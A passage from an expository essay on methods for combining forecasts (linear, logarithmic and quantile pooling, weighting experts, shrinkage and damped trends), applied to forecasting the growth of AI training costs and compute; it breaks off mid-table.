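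In a test with simulated epidemics, four models predicted infections over a year in a population of 1,000, each with a different rate of transmission. In one version, two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wears off. Epidemics in which immunity wore off tended either to die out after 500 to 1,000 cases or to become permanent and cause 1,500 to 2,000. The second peak of the quantile-averaged forecast fell between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few epidemics ended up. The linear pool did better than quantile averaging on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

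Whether immunity lasted hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, because that week came during the first wave. The models' forecasts of this number differed mainly because their transmission rates differed. Quantile averaging did better on 54% of outcomes, rising to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. These simulations support the rule, but they were partly built to illustrate it, with outcomes generated by the same kind of model as the forecasts.

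A forecaster can check whether estimates could plausibly be noisy measurements of the same number. The fast trend and Cotra's estimate differ by 0.34. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be √(0.058² + 0.061²) = 0.084, so the gap is about four standard deviations, which chance almost never produces. Either the two estimates describe different futures, or at least one interval is much too narrow. In both cases, a pooled standard deviation of 0.07 is too small.

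By contrast, Cottier's two ways of measuring the trend for all systems gave 0.51 and 0.44. These differ by about one standard deviation, so they look like two estimates of the same slope. He still combined them in a linear pool, which gave an interval of 0.37 to 0.56. Quantile averaging with roughly the same weights would have given 0.42 to 0.56.

Some forecasters deal with disagreement by trimming, which means dropping the most extreme values before averaging. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate, the trimmed linear pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes for the worst week. With only three estimates, though, dropping the highest and lowest leaves only the middle one. For training costs, that would discard both the fast trend and Cotra's forecast, the two estimates that are hard to decide between.

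### What the linear pool guarantees

The linear pool also protects against very poor scores. Forecasters often grade a distribution with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the density the distribution gave to the value that occurred. Higher scores are better, and the unit is the nat. A distribution that gave the true value a third as much density as another scores 1.1 nats lower.

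The linear pool's density is a sum of terms that can't be negative, and one of those terms is *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*). Hence

*f*(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*), and so ln *f*(*x*) ≥ ln *f*ᵢ(*x*) − ln(1/*w*ᵢ).

The pool's log score is never worse than that of estimate *i* by more than ln(1/*w*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is that estimate's weight. With three equally weighted estimates, the pool's score is at most ln 3 (about 1.1 nats) worse than the best estimate's, and the forecaster doesn't need to know beforehand which estimate that will be.

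The other two pools offer no such protection. These are the scores each would get for three possible growth rates:

| Pool | Truth is 0.15 | Truth is 0.30 | Truth is 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic | −1.0 | 1.8 | −2.1 |
| Quantile average | 0.0 | 1.7 | −2.8 |

If growth turns out to be 0.49, the fast trend alone would score 1.9. The linear pool would score 1.1 nats less, the logarithmic pool 4.0 less and quantile averaging 4.7 less. The linear pool loses the least in this case, but if growth turns out to be 0.30 (middle column), it scores nearly two nats less than either of the other two methods.

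The guarantee only compares the pool with the three estimates in it, so if all three are badly wrong, the pool may be too. It also applies to each forecast separately, so someone who makes twenty forecasts with fixed equal weights could lose 1.1 nats to the best source on each. If the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the sources that have done well, the total loss to the best source over the whole series stays within 1.1 nats.

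### Is the linear pool too wide?

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) contains the main theoretical objection to the linear pool. It proves that if several different forecasts are each well calibrated, any linear pool of them is underconfident, meaning its intervals are too wide.

Over many forecasts, outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of a well-calibrated forecaster's distributions. In a linear pool, an outcome's percentile is the weighted average of its percentiles in the separate forecasts. Unless those percentiles are perfectly correlated, averaging pulls them towards the middle, so outcomes land near the centre of the pool too often and in its tails too rarely.

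A linear pool can be too wide and still beat the best single forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan combined eight forecasts of the highest temperature two days ahead at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and tested the result on 559 days. The pool was clearly too wide, but its average score was better than that of the best single forecast (−2.010 nats against −2.041). Narrowing the pool raised the score further, to −1.960. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the same correction raised the score by only 0.001 nats.

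Gneiting and Ranjan studied two corrections to the linear pool. The spread-adjusted pool shrinks each distribution around its own median before averaging; for the Seattle temperatures, the best factor was 0.77. The beta-transformed pool passes the linear pool's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve. Both worked well, although *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the plain linear pool is still more common in practice than the beta-transformed one. Both corrections must be fitted to past cases. The Seattle study had 500, but someone forecasting the growth of training costs over a decade has none. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the simple linear pool may be the best choice when data are scarce.

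Their theorem also assumes that the separate forecasts are well calibrated. If they are too narrow, as intervals from trend fits usually are, the extra width of the linear pool can correct for this. The objection is therefore much weaker for growth forecasts than for weather forecasts.

### Evidence on averaging quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, make the best-known case for quantile averaging. They showed that a quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool but always less variance. On forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, quantile averaging did better than the linear pool, even in cases where the linear pool was already overconfident. A narrower forecast would normally make overconfidence worse, but they suggest that the shape of the quantile average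 can make up for this.

By contrast, Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found that quantile averaging often failed a calibration test. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered questions from their own fields, all with known answers. For each study, he tested whether the combined forecast could plausibly be well calibrated. At the usual 5% level, quantile averaging failed in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2.

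A likely reason is that most of the experts were poorly calibrated, since only 26% of them passed the same test individually. If experts give intervals that are too narrow, averaging the widths keeps them too narrow. The linear pool widens the forecast whenever the experts disagree, which offsets some of the overconfidence. But professional forecasters of next year's inflation work from much the same published figures, so their differences may be mostly noise.

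Cooke also found that quantile averages were about twice as informative as the linear pool, meaning that they concentrated their probability much more. On a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness, the two methods nearly tied, at 0.14 for quantile averaging and 0.15 for the linear pool. Still, a forecaster who is mainly worried about missing an extreme outcome should give more weight to the 28 failures.

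No general theory settles what to average. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and found no consensus on the best way to combine experts' forecasts. The linear pool suits the three estimates of training costs better because they disagree widely and their intervals are narrow.

### The logarithmic pool and small probabilities

Suppose all the experts learn a new fact and agree on what it implies. With the logarithmic pool, updating each expert's distribution and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool lacks this attractive property.

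The weakness of the logarithmic pool is that if any one source gives a growth rate zero probability, the combined forecast does too, regardless of the other sources. Small probabilities have a similar but milder effect. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10% chance that fast growth lasts ten years and another thinks there is a 1% chance. For a yes-or-no question like this, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2%, while the linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 5.5%. If the lower estimate were one in a million, the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.03%, while the linear pool would only fall to 5%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool when the forecaster has no idea which expert to trust.

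A careless expert who says "one in a million" can make a logarithmic pool's combined probability far too low. But a linear pool hardly distinguishes between one in a thousand and one in a million, so it wastes the knowledge of an expert who can tell them apart. When a decision depends on whether very fast growth is possible, ignoring that possibility is usually a worse mistake than giving it too much weight.

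### Extremizing

A combined forecast should sometimes be more confident than any of the forecasts that go into it. Suppose two people each see a different half of the evidence about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, and each puts the probability of yes at 70%. Someone who saw all the evidence would have two separate reasons to say yes, and should be more than 70% sure. Moving a combined probability further from 50% in this way is called extremizing.

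An example from Gneiting and Ranjan allows an exact calculation. The outcome depends on two independent factors, and each forecaster sees only one of them. Let Φ be the function that turns a position on the standard normal curve into a cumulative probability. If both factors have a variance of one, the correct combination of the two probabilities is

*p* = Φ(1.41 Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) + 1.41 Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

The weights add up to 2.8 instead of one. If both forecasters say 70%, the right answer is 93%, but it would still be 70% if they had both seen the same factor.

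For growth rates, the counterpart is to multiply the distributions without first raising them to the power of one third. With the three estimates for training costs, this gives a centre of 0.31, a standard deviation of 0.038 and a 90% interval of 0.24 to 0.37, which contains none of the three original central estimates.

That interval can't be justified, because the estimates are neither independent nor consistent with each other. Cottier's two trends are based on many of the same systems, and Cotra knew about the recent growth in spending when she made her forecast. Extremizing is appropriate only when forecasters have different information.

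### Combining the reasons instead of the numbers

Gneiting and Ranjan point out that, in theory, it is best to combine the information behind the forecasts and make a new forecast from it. Pooling the forecasts themselves is the fallback when that isn't possible. In their share-price example, a single model that used both forecasters' ideas scored slightly better than any pool of the two separate models.

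Cotra expected fast growth in training costs to last for a while before slowing down, so a forecaster can put both views into a single model, with growth of 0.49 OOM per year up to some date and 0.15 after it. If the slowdown comes after four years, growth over the decade averages 0.29 OOM per year.

So a middle value can be right even when two theories disagree completely about what happens after the slowdown. If the slowdown is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years, the average rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.49. It then has a 29% chance of lying between 0.30 and 0.40, compared with 6% in the linear pool. The assumption about timing is crude, but the forecaster can debate it with an expert and revise it as spending figures come in.

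## How should the weights be chosen?

The examples so far gave the three growth estimates equal weight, which is hard to defend if one source has been much more accurate than the others. The classic solution, which Bates and Granger published in 1969, is to choose the weights that make the combined forecast's errors as small as possible, given how large each source's past errors were and how closely those errors moved together.

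Take two forecasts that are right on average. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*V*(*w*) = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂.

The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to *w* is zero, which happens at

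*w*\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose the better forecast has a typical error of 1 and the other has 1.5. The best weights then depend heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
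| 0.8 | 124% | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 164% | 0.88 | 1.22 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the worse forecast gets a weight of −24%. If the better forecast is 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year and the worse one is 0.40, the formula gives 0.28, which is below both. The two forecasts usually miss in the same direction, and the worse one misses by more, so when the worse forecast is higher, both are probably too high.

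Few forecasters would trust that result, usually with good reason. A correlation of 0.8 measured on 20 past forecasts has a 90% interval of about 0.6 to 0.9, and over that range the best weight on the better forecast goes from 93% to 164%. The problem gets worse with more sources, since the formula needs ten error sizes and 45 correlations for ten experts.

The error sizes also have to come from actual forecasts. For the trend, the relevant error is how far forecasts missed when people extended similar trends over the same horizon. The interval around a fitted trend is not a substitute, because it leaves out the risk that the trend will change.

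### Why plain averages are hard to beat

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts and reports that a plain average often beats more sophisticated weighting, which should do better in theory. Clemen asked for an explanation in a 1989 survey of the early studies, and Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

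Most explanations start from the error in estimating the weights. The formula for *V*(*w*) can be rewritten as

*V*(*w*) = *V*(*w*\*) + (*w* − *w*\*)² × *D*,

where *D* is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Any wrong weight therefore costs accuracy in proportion to the square of its distance from the best weight. Equal weights are wrong by a fixed amount, *w*\* − ½. Estimated weights are wrong by a random amount that shrinks as past forecasts accumulate. The plain average wins for as long as the random error is typically larger than the fixed one.

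If two forecasts have uncorrelated, normally distributed errors with typical sizes of 1 and 1.5, weights fitted by regression become more accurate than the plain average after about eight past forecasts. If the typical sizes are 1 and 1.1, it takes about 110, and even perfect weights would reduce the typical error by less than half a percent compared with the plain average.

Using simulations and an empirical study, Smith and Wallis found in 2009 that when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them loses more accuracy than it gains. According to Wang and colleagues, Elliott later worked out how large the gains from the best weights can be and found that they are often too small to make up for the estimation error.

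Bates and Granger themselves suggested a simpler method for practical use, which ignores the correlations and weights each source by the inverse of its average squared error. Two follow-up studies found that this worked better than estimating the correlations. In the example above, it gives the better forecast a weight of 69% whatever the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8, the typical error is 1.10, compared with 1.19 for equal weights and 1.00 for the better forecast alone.

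A plain average can be worse than using the best source alone. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, their equal-weight average beats the better one only if the other's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to 1.11. The puzzle is a reason not to fine-tune the weights among sources of similar quality, but a forecaster still has to decide which sources are good enough to include.

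Recent results mostly fit this explanation. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two standard kinds of time-series forecast and tested it on a large public archive. The network beat a plain average of the two in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. McAndrew and colleagues report that advanced ways of weighting experts have improved only marginally on equal weights.

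Other methods sometimes do better than equal weights. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* found that equal weights did worse than most other methods, both in simulations and on real forecasts. Learned weights also did well in the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 time series. A method that used 42 features of each series to weight nine models came second overall. But it could learn from the whole collection which models suit which kind of series, and an equally weighted combination still came third on the yearly series.

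A ten-year forecast of training costs has no such record, so equal weights are a sensible starting point, and unequal weights need some other justification.

### Experts who read the same trend

A common reason to depart from equal weights is that some of the sources rest on the same evidence. Suppose *n* estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

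*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Clemen and Winkler analysed this loss in 1985. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources are worth | 10 sources are worth | Unlimited sources are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

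Averaging three independent estimates cuts the typical error by 42%. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by 7%, and adding more experts can't raise that reduction above 11%.

Correlations this high are plausible for growth forecasts. If the experts all start from the same fitted trend and make small adjustments, they will all miss in the same direction when the trend bends. A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in each expert's error comes from a component they all share. Their forecasts may still differ widely, for instance because one expert is usually more cautious, so a spread of opinions doesn't show that their errors are independent.

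If all sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, equal weights are still exactly right. The correlation only affects how confident the forecaster should be when the sources agree. The weights should change when some sources share more evidence than others. Suppose three experts have all read the same trend and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while a fourth source, just as accurate, uses unrelated evidence. The weights that minimise the variance of the forecast error are then 46% for the fourth source and 18% for each expert, instead of 25% each.

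A forecaster who can't measure the correlations can get close to this by averaging the sources that share evidence, then averaging the groups. In this example, that gives the fourth source a weight of 50%.

For training costs, Cottier's trends for all systems and for large systems (0.49 and 0.20 OOM per year) come from overlapping data. Averaging them first gives 0.345, and averaging that with Cotra's 0.15 gives about 0.25. This implies growth of about 300× over ten years, compared with 631× if all three rates get equal weight. The grouping is debatable, because Cotra's estimate isn't fully independent of the two trends either.

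### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts rarely have a track record on the question that matters, but a forecaster can create one by testing them on related questions. In Roger Cooke's method, each expert gives a median and a 90% interval for each of several quantities whose true values the forecaster knows but the expert does not. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the real question.

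Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, used this method in a survey about long-run economic growth. Nine experts answered 11 test questions. Each expert received two scores:

- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Such an expert expects 5% of the true values to fall below the interval, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and its upper end, and 5% above.
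- Informativeness is higher when the expert's intervals are narrower.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, usually 0.05, gets no weight. With a cut-off like this, experts who want as much weight as possible do best in the long run by stating what they really believe.

In the growth survey, the experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.71 and their informativeness scores from 0.29 to 1.13, so accuracy affected the weights far more. Six of the nine experts passed the cut-off and received weights from 3% to 30%. The panel was unusually good compared with those in Cooke's earlier studies.

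| Combination | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance weights | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Both combinations were acceptably calibrated, but the performance-weighted one was more informative. By the researchers' rule of thumb, halving the informativeness score means the 90% intervals are twice as wide.

They also tried the cut-off that gave the best combined score on the test questions, but it put all the weight on one expert. Removing that expert would have changed the result about as much as the experts differed from one another, so they kept the conventional cut-off, with which removing any one expert changed the result little.

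In 2008, Clemen objected that the early evidence for Cooke's method tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. The usual answer is cross-validation, which sets the weights using some of the test questions, scores the combination on the rest, and repeats this for many splits. Rennert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Colson and Cooke in which performance weights beat equal weights on such tests. Cooke co-wrote both works, though other researchers have run similar tests.

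With only 11 questions, luck has a large effect on the scores, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose an expert's intervals miss one true value and the other ten fall evenly on both sides of the medians. The accuracy score is 0.71. With two misses on the same side, it is 0.31, with three 0.08 and with four 0.01. One extra miss can therefore cut an expert's weight by more than half. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. So if two such experts are equally informative, one will get more than twice the other's weight about half the time.

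Rennert and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences between experts' scores by shuffling the answers at random among the experts 1,000 times. The real panel's informativeness scores varied more than those in every shuffled panel, so some experts really did give narrower intervals than others. But its accuracy scores varied more than those in only 30.5% of the shuffled panels. They concluded that chance did not explain the differences, but their test gives little support for that conclusion about accuracy, which largely determines the weights.

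Test questions also have to resemble the real one. An economist who knows how uncertain recent economic statistics are may have no special insight into the year 2200, and nobody can check whether skill on the test questions carries over until the outcomes arrive. Performance weights are most useful for removing experts whose intervals are plainly too narrow, which can be detected with 11 questions. They are less useful for deciding whether one sound expert should get 15% and another 30%.

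### Learning from results as they arrive

If forecasts come due regularly, the weights can follow the results. Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior weight for each source and multiplies it, after each outcome, by the probability density the source gave to that outcome. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) gives the version with equal starting weights:

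*w*ₖ = exp(*S*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*S*ⱼ),

where *S*ₖ is the sum of source *k*'s logarithmic scores so far. "Exponential weights" is the more general method, in which the forecaster first multiplies each total by a learning rate. A rate below one makes the weights move more slowly.

The weights can change very fast. If one of two sources scores half a nat better in each round, its weight is 62% after one round, 92% after five and 99% after ten. This suits a stable environment, but after a sudden change, the long record can keep most of the weight on a source that no longer predicts well. The 2025 paper therefore also tests a version that counts only the last 24 months.

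A forecaster cannot learn from a single ten-year forecast until the decade is over. Past data help only a little, because Cottier's data contain just one complete decade. Starting a new ten-year window every year would produce more cases, but they would overlap heavily and mostly repeat the same evidence.

Adjusting the weights every year by scoring each source's forecast can reward the wrong source. If the three training-cost distributions from the previous section start with equal weights and costs grow by 0.49 OOM in the first year, Bayesian updating puts 99.6% of the weight on the fast trend. But Cotra's slow rate applied only after 2025, so a fast year before then would have been no evidence against her view. The update would still have left her view with almost no weight just before the period it covered.

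To learn from early results, the forecaster needs each source's predictions over time, including for the first few years. If two sources give the same predictions for those years and differ only later, the early results can't show which is more accurate, so the weights should stay the same.

### The precedent from long-run economic growth

Economists who study climate change have faced the same problem. Carbon dioxide emitted today will do damage for centuries, so they need growth forecasts that extend too far ahead for anyone to test. They have a statistical record and estimates from a panel of experts, but no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

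*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared expert estimates with a statistical model of slow movements in past growth. The experts were economists, who gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of future growth in six groups of countries. The main result was median growth in world output per person of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Within one standard deviation of the median, the average person's income could rise anywhere from about 2.4-fold to 17-fold over the 90 years. This range was much wider than the one in the scenarios climate researchers were using.

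Rennert and colleagues merged the two sources into one forecast. For the statistical source, they used the model in Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*. It treats each country's income per person as a common path for the developed economies plus that country's own deviation from it. Fitted to data from 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, the model produces 2,000 equally likely futures up to 2300. Even with more than a century of data, its range for the next hundred years is very wide.

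The experts were ten economists, whom the team interviewed for about two hours each in 2019 and 2020. Asking them about every country would have taken too long, so they gave percentiles only for average income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The team left one expert's answers out of the final survey because they allowed for the end of civilisation, which the team considered outside the survey's scope. Most experts expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their combined forecast had a lower median and a narrower range than the statistical model's in all four years.

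The team then combined the sources in three steps:

1. It averaged the experts' distributions using Cooke's performance weights. Equal weights gave a somewhat higher median, but the difference had almost disappeared by 2300.
2. It averaged the result with the statistical model's distribution, using a linear pool. The experts' weight rose in a straight line from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2200, which makes it about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100.
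3. It changed the probabilities of the 2,000 futures until they matched these target distributions.

The third step reweights the model's futures to match the targets. Suppose 20% of the futures lie above some income level in 2100 and the target is 10%. Each future above that level then counts half as much as before, and each one below it counts 1.125 times as much. This disturbs the match for other years, so the procedure cycles through the years until all of them fit. The team trimmed a few extreme values but otherwise left the futures unchanged, so the forecast kept the model's detail about how countries' incomes move together, which the experts had not been asked about.

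The resulting world forecast in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) has median growth in output per person of 0.88% a year from 2020 to 2300, with a 90% interval of 0.17% to 2.7%. Over those 280 years, output per person would multiply by about 1.6 at the low end of the interval and about 1,700 at the high end.

The team used a detailed scoring procedure to weight the experts against each other, but set the experts' weight against the model by judgement, as a straight line that rose with the forecast horizon. The US National Academies had advised relying more on experts at longer horizons, where the future is less likely to resemble the past. The Academies didn't say how fast the experts' weight should rise. For 2100, where the experts and the model disagreed noticeably, the choice of line probably mattered more than whether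 the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

The same project used experts differently for population. Nine demographers reviewed a statistical forecast and agreed that its range for birth rates in 2300 was too narrow. The lower end for the world was 1.66 children per woman, and they considered 1.2 more plausible. The team widened the range by adding a source of random variation to the model. When experts can identify what is wrong with a model, forecasters can change the model instead of choosing a weight for the experts' estimates.

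Letting the weights change with the horizon is the most useful idea here for forecasts of AI. Suppose a forecaster of training costs starts with the fast trend of 0.49 OOM per year and moves in a straight line to Cotra's 0.15 over ten years. Forecast growth over the decade averages 0.32 OOM per year, the same as with fixed weights of one half, but costs grow 8.2× in the first two years instead of 4.4×. The hard part is choosing how quickly to shift the weights. Rennert and colleagues spread the change over 170 years, whereas spending on AI could run into limits within a few years.

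### Weighting rival models by judgement

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. It had no test questions or usable track record to base weights on, so it asked eight of its staff to weight the forecasts by judgement. Their individual weights show how much such judgements can vary.

The staff judged how likely each of five quantitative models was to have essentially the right assumptions and method. Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computation might be needed, then estimates when developers will be able to afford it. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model starts mainly from how long researchers have tried without success. The other three are based on past transitions between economic eras, the feasibility of simulating a human brain, and the rate of important discoveries in AI.

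| Model | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 50% | 14% to 83% |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 28% | 8% to 50% |
| Economic transitions | 8% | 16% | 4% to 29% |
| Brain simulation | 25% | 3% | 0% to 7% |
| Rate of discoveries | 8% | 3% | 0% to 15% |

Applying the average weights to these probabilities gives a 29% chance by 2050. (Epoch AI published 27%, because it first fitted a smooth curve to each model.) Equal weights would give 20%. The individual staff members' weights give results from 16% to 41%, even though all eight worked at the same organisation and judged the same five models.

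The staff also weighted five forecasts that people had made by overall judgement. These forecasts' probabilities for 2050 ranged from 40% to 63%, so no weighted average could fall outside that range. Before spending time on weights, a forecaster can compute the forecast under the most extreme weights a reasonable person might choose, to see whether the choice makes much difference.

Epoch AI combined the models and the personal forecasts separately, which gave a median date of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the forecasts. Averaging the two results would have counted some evidence twice, because Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her model, and Holden Karnofsky, another forecaster, had drawn on several of the models in the review.

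## How far should a fast trend be pulled back towards the historical average?

A forecaster who has only a recent trend and a historical average can combine them with a single number. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves an extreme or noisy estimate part of the way towards a long-run average:

forecast = average + *k* × (recent − average).

The factor *k* is the share of the gap between the recent growth rate and the historical average that the forecaster expects to last. If *k* is 1, the forecaster extends the recent trend, and if *k* is 0, the forecaster ignores it.

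Training compute doubled every 20 months before 2010 (0.18 OOM per year) and every six months from 2010 to 2022 (0.60 OOM per year).

| *k* | Forecast, OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 20 months | 63× |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 12 months | 1,100× |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 8 months | 55,000× |
| 1 | 0.60 | 6 months | 1,000,000× |

Raising *k* from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the ten-year forecast by almost 50, so the choice of *k* needs stronger evidence than an intuition that fast growth usually slows.

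With enough comparable cases, a forecaster can measure *k* by plotting each case's later growth against its earlier growth and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. The slope is usually below 1, partly because the earlier rates contain measurement error and partly because actual growth changes.

If true growth rates vary from case to case with variance *V*, and the fitted trend has an error variance of *E*, measurement error alone reduces *k* to *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*). For example, if true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM per year, *k* is 0.98 for Epoch AI's fourteen-year trend in training compute, which had a standard error of about 0.03. It falls to 0.35 for Epoch AI's trend fitted to the two years from February 2022, which had a standard error of about 0.27. For the long trend, nearly all the reason to pull the forecast back is therefore the chance that growth itself will change.

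### Booms in national economies

To measure how long unusual growth lasts, Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in income per person across decades in up to 142 countries. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another in one decade grew, on average, only 0.21 to 0.38 points faster in the next. For decades further apart, the difference was mostly below 0.2 points. A country's growth in one decade explained at most 13% of the variation in the next.

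Pritchett and Summers then applied such slopes to China and India, also allowing for each country's income level. China's income per person had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s, and the regression gave 5.0% for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after. India's had grown by 6.0% a year, and the regression gave 4.2% and 3.9% for the same two periods. They expected these slowdowns mainly because rapid growth tends not to last. The OECD's forecasts at the time were well above 6% for both countries up to 2030.

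Professional forecasters pull fast growth back towards the average, but apparently not enough. In the International Monetary Fund's October 2013 forecasts, the slope of predicted growth on past growth was 0.48, while the slope for actual growth over similar periods was about 0.26.

A slope of 0.3 may be too low for booms. When Pritchett and Summers fitted separate slopes, they got 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for countries growing more slowly, so slumps faded much faster than booms. China and India, the two countries they were writing about, were already exceptions to the pattern. Growth in both sped up in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, and India's sped up again in the mid-2000s.

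It is also unclear how well *k* carries over from countries to AI. These regressions pull a country towards the average of all countries in the same period, whereas a forecaster of training compute usually pulls the trend towards its own historical average. Data on many technologies that each went through an investment boom would be a closer equivalent.

### Damped trends

Businesses that forecast sales of thousands of products need a rule they can apply automatically. A common one estimates the current level and trend of each series and extends the trend in a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested a version that lets the trend fade. The forecast for *m* periods ahead is

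level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × trend,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method fits to each series. If φ is 1, the trend continues in full. If it is 0.9, each period adds 90% as much as the one before.

Damping the trend reduced the average forecast error in a test on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. The last observations of each series were held back to check the forecasts. One period ahead, the average error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Twelve periods ahead, it was 16.7% with damping and 19.9% without. The forecasts without damping extended the trend in a straight line and tended to overshoot.

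The gain came mainly from monthly and quarterly data. In a subset of 111 series, the method damped the trend in over 70% of the monthly and quarterly series but in only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had a strong trend. A rival method damped every series, and its forecasts fell well below the data when a trend was strong.

The evidence for damping yearly trends looks stronger in a later, larger test. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to 3,003 series and found damping in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how they set the starting values. For yearly series, the shares were 71% and 57%. But a series counts as damped whether φ is 0.99 or 0.5, so these figures don't show how strongly a forecaster should damp.

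For a growth forecast, the formula needs one change. Ordinary damping brings growth down to zero, whereas a forecaster who believes in the historical average should damp only the growth above it. With the two rates for training compute, this gives the following average growth rates:

| Horizon | *k* if φ = 0.9 | OOM per year | *k* if φ = 0.8 | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
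| 5 years | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 10 years | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 20 years | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The right *k* depends on the horizon. A forecaster who uses 0.3 for next year because it worked for forecasting national growth over decades will be far too cautious.

Gardner and McKenzie give φ a second meaning. In one model that justifies the method, the trend continues each period with probability φ and otherwise changes abruptly, rather than fading gradually. The smooth curve is then an average over many possible futures, each with a sudden break. If φ is 0.9 a year, the trend has a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

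### Technology costs

The costs of many technologies fall by a fairly steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead such trends can be trusted, using 53 technologies from transistors to beer. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. In an ordinary trend fit, a bad year leaves the line where it was. In a random walk, each shock permanently moves the starting point for later years, so the errors pile up.

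If the shocks have standard deviation *K* and the forecaster estimates μ from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is roughly

*K*² × (τ + τ² ÷ *m*).

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from having misjudged the trend. The second becomes the larger one once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. In multiples of *K*, the typical error is:

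| Horizon | 5 years of data | 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 |
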